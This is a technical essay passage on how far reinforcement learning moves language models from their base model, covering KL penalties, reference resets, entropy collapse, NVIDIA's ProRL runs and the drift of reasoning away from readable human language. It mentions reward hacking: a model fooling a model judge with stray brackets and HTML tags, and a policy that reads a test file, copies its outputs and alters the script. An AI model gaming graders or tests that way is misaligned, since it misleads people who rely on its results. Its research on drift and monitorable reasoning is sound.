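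The result also holds for a chain of behaviours in which each includes the one before. In the earlier coding example, the base model opened the test file in 1% of rollouts, and each later behaviour followed the one before it 1% of the time. A policy that always opens the file is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base model. Always copying the outputs as well adds another 4.6 nats, and so does always altering the script. The total is 13.8 nats, the same distance as going from one in a million to certainty in a single projection. The intermediate steps make the final behaviour much quicker to find, but they don't change its distance from the base model.

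In the ideal case, drift therefore depends on how unlikely the learned behaviour was under the base model. On-policy training will tend to keep the policy close to the base model if the base model already satisfied the reward 30% of the time, but not if only a one-in-a-million behaviour earns full reward and the policy can find it.

### Why real runs can move further than they need to

The theorem assumes that the trainer completes each projection, but policy-gradient methods take only a small step towards it. Even with a simple softmax policy, these steps can lead to a solution other than the nearest one. In Geodesic's example, the probability ratio between two equally good actions grows from 2:1 to 51:1, whereas the nearest solution would have left it unchanged. The drift there is 3.7 nats, only slightly more than the minimum of 3.4, but the excess can be much larger when there are many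 good answers and training concentrates on one of them.

The theorem also requires the policies to form an exponential family, a mathematical form that Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks don't generally have. A network may be unable to make one behaviour more likely without changing others that depend on the same weights. The nearest policy it can represent may then be further away than the formula suggests, or training may not find it.

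Errors in the projections are a particular problem for long runs, because the theorem holds only if their total stays finite however long training continues. There is no obvious reason to expect this in a run with a fixed learning rate and batch size, since sampling noise affects the thousandth update much as it affected the first. Each projection also starts from the current policy, so nothing in the objective reverses an accidental change that doesn't affect the reward. Such changes can accumulate without limit, for example in the wording of a model's reasoning.

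*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gives some evidence that ordinary runs drift more than their reward requires. It compared reinforcement learning alone with a method that also evolves the prompt, plotting reward against KL divergence from the base model. The combined method reached a given reward with less drift on three of four tasks, and the two curves coincided on the fourth, mathematics. The evolved prompts presumably produced some of the improvement that would otherwise have required changes to the weights.

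### When prompts stop teaching

GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts with mixed results. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* is mixed is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, a prompt the policy solves half the time has a 99% chance of producing a mixed group, meaning one with both successes and failures. The chance falls to 7.7% for a prompt solved either 99% or 1% of the time, and to 0.8% for one solved 99.9% of the time. Only mixed groups contribute to the gradient, so on a fixed set of prompts most of it disappears once the policy almost always solves some prompts and almost never solves the rest.

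Trainers can partly work around this by replacing prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discarded such prompts in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. At a 99% success rate, a trainer that also refills the batch would need to sample about 13 groups to find one with both successes and failures. This requires more sampling, but each update can still be as large as before.

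Another option is to make the policy try less likely answers. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on MATH, where the 4-billion-parameter version already solved 82.5% of test problems in its non-thinking mode. They sampled half of each group of answers normally. For the other half, they sampled the opening tokens normally, then chose each later token uniformly at random from the model's top candidates, excluding any below a minimum probability. This occasionally produces a wrong answer to an easy problem or a right answer to a hard one, which restores the mixed results within a group.

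| Qwen3-4B | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, non-thinking mode | 82.5% | 21.5% |
| After GRPO | 86.4% | 26.6% |
| After training with half of each group diversified | 90.8% | 41.7% |
| Before training, thinking mode | 89.9% | 42.1% |

The last row suggests that the extra movement mostly brought out an ability the model already had. With no further training, the model in its ordinary thinking mode does about as well as the best trained version does with thinking mode off.

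Any narrowing of the policy's answers has to come from prompts that still give mixed results, where the most common correct approach receives most of the reinforcement. Liang and colleagues say that the vanishing signal causes mode collapse, where the answers become nearly identical, but a zero gradient can't change the policy.

A solved prompt does not hold the policy in place. Even while all its rollouts succeed, gradients from other prompts can change how the policy answers it, because they update the same weights. If the answers start to fail, the reward pushes the policy back towards success, but not necessarily towards its old way of succeeding. Solved prompts therefore limit drift only if they make up most of the training mixture at once, and a supply of new tasks prevents that.

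### One new task after another

The essay *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* restates the nearest-solution argument in terms of the current policy, with each update aiming for the closest policy that solves the task. Staying close to the current policy is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the base model if the task keeps changing.

Suppose a policy learns ten unrelated tasks in turn, and for each one moves to the nearest policy that raises a behaviour from 1% to 90%. Measured on an equal mixture of prompts from all ten tasks, the drift is 0.38 nats after the first task and 3.8 nats after the tenth. The drift adds up even though each solution is the nearest available and no task interferes with another.

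Habits that carry over from one task to the next can add drift that isn't needed to solve the later tasks. If the first task raises a general habit from 1% to 99% of answers, and the second rewards answers equally with or without it, the second task's reward won't push the habit back down. On the second task's prompts, the habit alone puts the policy 4.5 nats from the base model. The solution to the second task nearest the base model would have kept the habit at 1%.

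*Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on five sequences of up to ten tasks, two of text problems and three of visual ones, with 500 updates per sequence. Training on later tasks reduced performance on earlier ones by only 2.47 percentage points on average. But the final models reached only 88% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks together, mainly because they learned each new task less well.

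In the ten-task sequence, the cosine between the gradients of different tasks averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82% of pairs. Luo, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks share reasoning skills, so that practising one helps with the others. But the same alignment makes drift add up faster. If the model moved equally far during each task, and those movements had the same average cosine as the gradients, the step-adding formula would give about 41 times the drift of a single task, compared with 10 times for independent directions. This estimate is rough because the cosines describe gradients, not the model's total movement during each task. It does show that a model can keep its old skills while moving steadily away from its base, so retained skills are poor evidence of low drift.

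Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning forget earlier tasks badly. They argue that previous tests were too easy because some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining. Their own test uses a sequence of five tasks released in 2025: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

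The two results may differ because of how closely the tasks are related. Each sequence in *Beyond Forgetting* comes from a single category, such as algebra or spatial reasoning, so the gradients of its tasks are likely to align. Medical questions and navigation probably have much less in common. Frontier training mixtures are broad, so the more varied sequence may better predict how they behave, although training on a mixture, unlike training on a strict sequence, keeps returning to earlier tasks.

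Luo, Wang and colleagues also show why the choice of prompts matters when measuring drift. They prove that the change in average reward on an earlier task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one. The divergence has to be measured on the *earlier* task's prompts, with partial answers written by the old policy. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 22 percentage points. The same figure measured on the current task's prompts gives no such guarantee, because a policy can stay put on those prompts while moving on others.

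Forgetting is only an indirect measure of distance from the base model. A direct test would measure the KL divergence from the original base model after each of many tasks, using the same varied set of prompts each time.

### When the policy stops exploring

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is zero when the next token is certain and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely. Entropy often starts to collapse early in reinforcement learning on language models. A policy that always responds the same way is unlikely to sample the next behaviour in a chain.

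Cui and colleagues followed entropy in 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Accuracy on held-out problems, *R*, followed average token entropy, *H*, along a simple curve:

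$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data, but hardly on the algorithm. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. If this pattern held everywhere, most long runs would stop improving very early.

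The cause is a correlation between what the policy already prefers and what earns reward. For a softmax policy under the plain policy gradient, Cui and colleagues derive the approximate change in entropy from one update:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a policy uses one strategy 90% of the time and another 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the common strategy is better and its share rises to 99%, entropy falls to 0.06 nats. If the rare strategy is better, entropy rises to 0.69 nats, when the two are equally common, and then falls. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. This fits the other evidence that such runs mostly reinforce what the model already tends to do. While a policy is adopting a rare strategy, entropy should rise temporarily at the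 choices involved, though an average over all tokens could easily hide the rise.

Falling entropy can reinforce itself because, as *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out, each update samples from a policy that the last one already narrowed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Online policy gradient can also increase entropy without an explicit bonus, although *ENVS* claims it can't. Cui and colleagues' formula allows an increase whenever rare actions do better than common ones, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes the same point about whole answers.

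Later experiments also weaken the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy was below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 was enough on its own to make entropy increase during training.

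In models trained only on mathematics, Jin and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied by benchmark, from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on instruction following. The curve is therefore best read as a description of runs in which nobody intervenes. Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal, and they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

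Low entropy limits drift less than it limits exploration. Suppose a base model solves a problem 30% of the time, using 100 equally common methods. Raising success to 90% while keeping all the methods equally common requires 0.79 nats of drift. Reaching 90% with only one of them requires 4.9 nats, though the policy has learned no new method. Entropy collapse can therefore increase the measured distance from the base model while making a new strategy less likely.

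Average entropy is also a crude measure of whether a policy still occasionally tries the next behaviour in a chain. At 0.07 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has 70 nats of entropy in total, as much as a choice among about 10³⁰ equally likely answers. But most of that variety could be in the wording rather than in what the policy tries.

Preventing entropy collapse can improve results, so developers have a strong incentive to do it. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of tokens, those with the highest covariance, caused most of the decline in entropy. Restraining the updates on these tokens raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. A KL penalty towards a reference model also kept entropy steady in their tests, but it lowered accuracy.

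## KL penalties to the base model, and why long runs loosen them

Because a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the base model applies throughout training, it limits how far the policy can drift, no matter how many updates are made. But in long runs, developers have tended to weaken the penalty, update the reference model, or drop both.

### Where a fixed reference stops the policy

The trainer maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no benefit, so every answer *y* satisfies

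$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)=c$$

where *c* is the same for all answers. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert shows that maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π\*. A longer run can get closer to π\*, but π\* itself depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. In the repeated exponential update, the exponent grew with every step. Here it stops at r/β.

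Suppose the base model uses a strategy one time in a million, and the strategy earns 1 more reward than the alternative. With β at 0.1, training can raise its odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability ends at 2.2% however long the run lasts. Always using the strategy would put the policy 13.8 nats from the base model, and the penalty of 1.38 would exceed the extra reward. Learning intermediate strategies first does not raise this limit, because it does not change the final policy's distance from the base model.

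A small change in β can remove the limit. With β at 0.072, the same strategy reaches 50%, and at 0.05 it reaches 99.8%. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can gain at most 1 in reward, so it cannot beat the base model on the penalized objective once its drift exceeds 1/β.

| β | Largest drift that reward can pay for (nats) | Rarest strategy that can reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
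| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴³ |

DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04, and Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open training codebase. The table assumes unscaled rewards, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. In a group with both successes and failures, a success then scores at least 2 more than a failure, which roughly halves the effective β. That would be enough for the one-in-a-million strategy to take over even at a β of 0.1.

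A KL penalty to a fixed reference model also reverses accidental changes in habit or wording, and this effect does not depend on rare strategies. It occurs because, at the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model.

### A weak base model gains less

The same formula explains why a penalty can help one model and hold back another. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied planning as the task of finding a path through a network. The model receives a start and a target, then writes the path one node at a time, and a valid path earns 1. They assume that each choice depends only on the current node and the target. When training with a penalty settles, each possible next node *k* has either zero probability or a probability of

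$$q(k)\propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\beta}$$

where *p(k)* is the chance that choosing *k* belongs to a valid path.

Take β = 0.2 and a choice between one node that always leads to success and another that never does. If the base model picks the good node 30% of the time, the trained model picks it 98% of the time. If the base model picks it 0.1% of the time, the trained model reaches only 13%.

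Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the expected variety of valid paths does not recover and tends to keep shrinking, even after the model reaches perfect training accuracy. They tested this with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 nodes. The unpenalized model eventually wrote only one path for each pair of start and target nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued. Penalized models kept writing many paths but made more mistakes on the training pairs, and a stronger penalty increased both the variety and the mistakes.

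A KL penalty can keep an uncommon stepping-stone behaviour available until it becomes useful, but it also limits how common that behaviour can become. The experiments used a very small model, so they show how this mechanism works more clearly than how strong it would be in a large model.

### What a reset changes

A reference reset replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy. If the trainer lets each round converge before resetting, the exponents add up, and after *k* rounds

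$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

For the one-in-a-million strategy at β = 0.1, a second round is enough to make it dominant.

| Converged rounds | Probability of the strategy | Drift from the base model (nats) | Divergence from that round's reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 3.8 |

The penalty in the second round is only 0.38, because the trainer now measures distance from a policy that already uses the strategy 2.2% of the time. The penalty for the same policy would be 1.38 if the trainer measured distance from the original base model.

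Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why a trainer might want to reset the reference. If the reference is fixed, the policy can get close to the highest reward only under a weak penalty. They prove that a weak penalty can let the best answer become exponentially rare during training while the average reward keeps rising, much as an action worth 0.9 can displace one worth 1.0. A strong penalty with frequent resets avoids this by accumulating modest local improvements from each round.

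The guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO that learn on top of fixed features. The bounds on training steps and samples still grow with the number of attempts the base model needs to find a best answer. Resets therefore remove the limit on how likely a rare strategy can become, but finding that strategy can still take a long time. Resets also make accidental changes harder to reverse, because each new reference includes whatever behaviors the policy has picked up since the last one.

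*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that *k* converged rounds have the same optimum as a single run with β divided by *k*. In the paper's summarization experiment, though, no fixed β matched resetting. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. The paper attributes the gain to long rounds, which let training settle in regions where the learned reward model is more accurate.

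Resets did not always help. A different 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% on the same task without resets and 82.0% with them. On a set of general instructions, resets did worse than a fixed penalty at two of three model sizes.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training

The best-documented long run with resets comes from NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

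NVIDIA set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.0001. Other groups had dropped the penalty, but NVIDIA kept it because its starting model could already write coherent reasoning. Even at this small weight, the penalty helped prevent entropy collapse. As training continued, however, it came to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank.

That is surprising, since such a small β puts almost no limit on the optimum. The way the trainer estimated the penalty may be part of the reason. For each sampled token, the estimate is

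$$x-\ln x-1,\qquad x=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.01% and the reference gives 90%, *x* is 9,000 and the estimate is about 8,990. Multiplying the estimate by 0.0001 gives 0.9, about as large as an ordinary advantage. A few such tokens could cause a spike even while the average divergence stays modest.

NVIDIA responded by resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's stored state. The training consisted of eight consecutive runs.

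| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, with a context of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset, with the same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Answers suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself without stopping |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
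| 6–7 | 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, with two resets | Scores and answer lengths rose |
| 8 | A 16,000-token context, with 16 rollouts again | Slight gains on hard mathematics and larger ones elsewhere |

When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, its score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. A reset restored progress, but it changed both the reference and the optimizer, so their effects can't be separated. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps and kept the optimizer's state. That version ran for 3,000 steps, which implies roughly 6 to 15 resets, compared with 2,000 steps for the first version. The newer version also changed the learning algorithm and the length penalty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of resetting the reference either.

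Resetting the reference model makes KL charts easy to misread. KL measured from the latest reference drops to zero at each reset, even though the policy has not changed. To find the total drift, researchers would have to keep measuring KL from the original starting model.

*Scaling Up RL* reports average gains of 14.7% in mathematics (15.7% elsewhere in the paper), 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the improvement in reasoning because the starting model often failed even easy arithmetic tasks by putting its answers in the wrong format. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on several harder categories, including games and code puzzles.

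### Did the long runs solve new problems?

NVIDIA says that ProRL v2 achieves strong pass rates on tasks where the starting model always failed. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Its results are less favourable than NVIDIA's summary, but it is not an independent replication because several of the researchers also worked on ProRL.

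Across 3,404 questions, ProRL v2 solved 48 that the starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, success on the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. In three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept an advantage at the largest number of attempts tested. The 48 new successes may therefore include some real discoveries, although a model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a question could still have a true success rate of about one in 2,700.

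*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that standard RLVR makes some previously unsolved problems solvable but makes a larger number unsolvable. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Findings differ on whether gains or losses come first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that early training may narrow what a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two mathematics benchmarks, where coverage rose partway through training but ended below its starting level.

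Resetting the reference did not keep ProRL improving indefinitely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from the 3,000-step model in two ways.

| Continued training | Mathematics | Coding | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 191 steps with 512 rollouts per prompt | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

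The gains are small, and the second method ran for 174 hours to the first's 134, but it had passed the first method's final scores after 98 hours. The bottleneck was probably exploration. If a model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, the chance of sampling at least one success is 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 40% with 512.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) also found resets useful when training had to change a model greatly, in this case to make it reason almost entirely in a new language. Removing both the KL penalty and the resets substantially reduced performance, though the experiment did not test them separately.

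### From a drift budget to no penalty

Developers have gradually stopped using the reference model to control total drift. The first work on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to stay near it. Lambert gives the rule as

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\Big)$$

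If the target is 10 nats and drift reaches 12, β rises by 2% at each update until drift returns to the target. This keeps drift near the target even when more drift would bring more reward. With a constant β, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of drift.

Later recipes mostly use a small constant β or none. When they use a reference model, it is typically a snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so it already differs somewhat from the raw pretrained model. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and OLMo among the 2025 models trained without a penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his collaborators found that a small penalty made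 training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their main problem was divergence from the policy that generated the rollouts, and it worsened in tasks with more than ten turns.

Accounts of the Kimi models appear to conflict. Ackermann and colleagues say that Kimi's developers kept a KL penalty in 2025 for stability, while Lambert counts K2 to K3 among the recipes without one. Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation by showing that Kimi's 2025 objective implicitly penalizes distance from the most recent policy, which restrains each step but not the total drift.

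The harm from dropping the penalty depends on how reliable the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, scoring its answers with either an exact check or a small language model.

| Training | Accuracy with an exact check | Accuracy with a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |

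The penalty made almost no difference with an exact check, but training without it destroyed the model's accuracy when the judge did the grading. Ackermann and colleagues saw a smaller model learn to fool the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags, although the penalty improved that model's average accuracy only from 20.7% to 24.2%. Lambert likewise argues that developers can relax the penalty because verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimize than reward models, but that reasoning does not apply when another model grades the work.

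### When the starting point moves

Even a strict penalty limits drift only from the model the developers choose as the reference. NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Drift measured from the small model excludes whatever it had already learned from R1's reinforcement learning.

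DeepSeek-R1's training included a similar loop. Its developers used a checkpoint from one stage of reinforcement learning to write examples, fine-tuned their pretrained model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

Training a new model on an old one's outputs can have the same effect as a reference reset. Suppose a penalty of 0.1 limits the one-in-a-million strategy to 2.2% in the first model. If the next model learns from the first model's outputs to use the strategy equally often, and then trains with the same penalty, the strategy reaches 99.8%. Even if those outputs make up only 1% of the relevant training data and the strategy is absent from the rest, the next model starts at about 0.02% and can reach 83%.

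This calculation assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Developers usually select the outputs they train on, and selecting for correct answers would make a successful strategy even more common. Developers could keep the strategy from being passed on by filtering it out, but only if they could recognize it.

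## Drift in what the reward does not check: the language of reasoning

In RLVR, the automatic check usually covers only the final answer. A model gets the same reward for the same answer whether it writes its reasoning in plain English, a mixture of languages or fragments that nobody could follow. *Language drift* is the movement of a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human language.

As the stock-phrase example showed, a verbal habit can move the policy several nats from the base model without making it better or worse at the task. GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, so it can spread an odd word that contributed nothing. Over many batches these accidents mostly average out, unless the word is slightly more common in correct answers. Suppose that answers succeed 50% of the time, and answers containing the word succeed 51% of the time. Dividing this difference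 by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives an advantage gap of 0.02. In the idealised update with a learning rate of 0.01, the word then takes about 23,000 updates to go from 1% to half of all answers. If answers containing the word succeed 60% of the time, it takes about 2,300. If the word makes no difference, and its advantage is +1 or −1 at random, moving that far would typically take about 210,000 updates.

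Longer runs therefore give weaker habits time to spread, and a habit with even a small benefit should spread well before one with no benefit. But a model has thousands of verbal habits, and a few may become much more or less common by chance.

### Agents that left human language

Researchers saw language drift well before they trained reasoning models, according to the history in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026). In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel trained simple agents from scratch and rewarded them for reaching goals together. The agents invented a code that combined abstract symbols much as a language combines words. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) started from language models and had them play referential games, in which one agent describes an object so that another can pick it out. The meanings of some words shifted during training. The reward depended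 on whether the agents understood each other, so a word could take on a new meaning without lowering the reward if both agents shared that meaning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without a conversation partner, but its reasoning was still hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Adding a language-specific penalty made the reasoning more readable but lowered the model's performance. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether this counts as true language drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

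### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a policy π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where *x* is a prompt and $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute that distribution, so the proofs treat it as a fixed but unknown point. This is not the same quantity as drift from the base model, and it puts the human distribution first.

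**The first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited language drift.** The proof constructs a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the most likely correct answer. It then mixes this policy into the base model in growing proportions. As the proportion grows, language drift increases without limit, but expected reward never falls below the base model's.

The proof defines a training run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. This definition doesn't require sampling or gradients and doesn't limit step size, so a single jump from the base model to one of these blends qualifies. A real on-policy trainer would almost never sample the least human-like reasoning available, so it could not reinforce that reasoning directly. The theorem therefore shows that extreme drift can occur without expected reward falling, but not that training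 produces such drift.

A KL penalty with weight β to a fixed reference model would also restore a limit on language drift. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty never reduces an answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Its language drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β, which is 25 nats at a β of 0.04.

**The second theorem sets a finite limit on how far supervised fine-tuning can move a model from human language.** The training data lie at a fixed distance from human language, so a model that never fits the data worse than it did at the start can't drift arbitrarily far. However, the limit can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the data. If a passage has 100 tokens, each half as likely in the data as in human writing, that ratio is 2¹⁰⁰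 and the limit is above 10³⁰ nats. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run can drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

**The third theorem is that for every limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.** Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that, at the frontier, developers can't make written reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

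The proof supports a much narrower conclusion. The best policy never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes write, and language drift is infinite by definition when a policy gives zero probability to something people write. The trade-off can therefore come entirely from the answers, even if the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller reply that human reasoning usually leads to wrong answers on problems people find hard, so a model that gave correct answers after the same reasoning would have to be using the words in a new sense.

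But a model could also learn to write correct human reasoning that people seldom produce. A proof that one person in a million would find can still be perfectly readable. The earlier formula for the least drift that an improvement requires, with the human distribution put first, gives the minimum language drift:

| How often people are right | How often the model is right | Least language drift (nats) |
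|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 2.3 |

At each of these minimums, the model writes only solutions that people also write, and only their frequencies change. The minimum becomes infinite only at a success rate of exactly 100%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge they have not established how steep the trade-off is on real tasks, and they did not test it experimentally.

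Their definition also counts lost variety as language drift, so entropy collapse alone can score higher than reasoning that is mostly unreadable. Suppose people solve a problem in 100 equally common ways. A model that uses one of them 99% of the time, and the others equally often in the remaining 1%, has a language drift of 4.5 nats, even though it writes only ordinary prose. A model that writes like a person 10% of the time and produces gibberish otherwise has a language drift of at most 2.3 nats.

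### Three small models on school mathematics

The theorems don't establish when language drift happens in practice. Sullivan and Koller suggest it is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If a task only requires what the model can already do, training should settle on a nearby solution, as *RL's Razor* predicts, and leave the language unchanged.

They tested this on three base models, using GSM8K. For each model, they did five runs of DAPO and five of supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, each with a different random seed. To measure legibility, they cut each trained model's reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test,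 the readers were the models from the other four runs with the same base model and training method.

Before training, the models answered and then kept inventing further questions until they ran out of space, so the table gives their accuracy on the first and last answers separately. The legibility rows give the area between the two methods' curves across the cut-off points, with checkpoints matched for accuracy. Negative values mean the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

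| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (first / last answer) | 6% / 2% | 2% / 1% | 41% / 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside readers | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible than their supervised counterparts, while Qwen did not. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after its first answer, so it had little new to learn. Sullivan and Koller predicted this pattern. The answers also depended on the reasoning, since replacing it with reasoning from another question made the original answer much less likely in every group of runs.

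The changes are small, however. Each tenth of the text probably counts as one unit in the areas. If the whole text were instead scaled from 0 to 1, Qwen's +0.39 would require an average gap of more than 40 percentage points, even though some cut-offs leave little or nothing to read. With tenths as units, Llama's −0.28 is an average gap of about three points. The sample texts are stilted but legible. In one, Llama calls a $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog". In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" to mean two fewer than 25.

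A lower score could also result from the decisive calculation coming later, rather than from stranger language. The models trained by reinforcement learning often restate each quantity before using it, which may push that calculation nearer to the end. A reader who sees only the first 70% of the reasoning would then guess less accurately, even if every sentence were clear.

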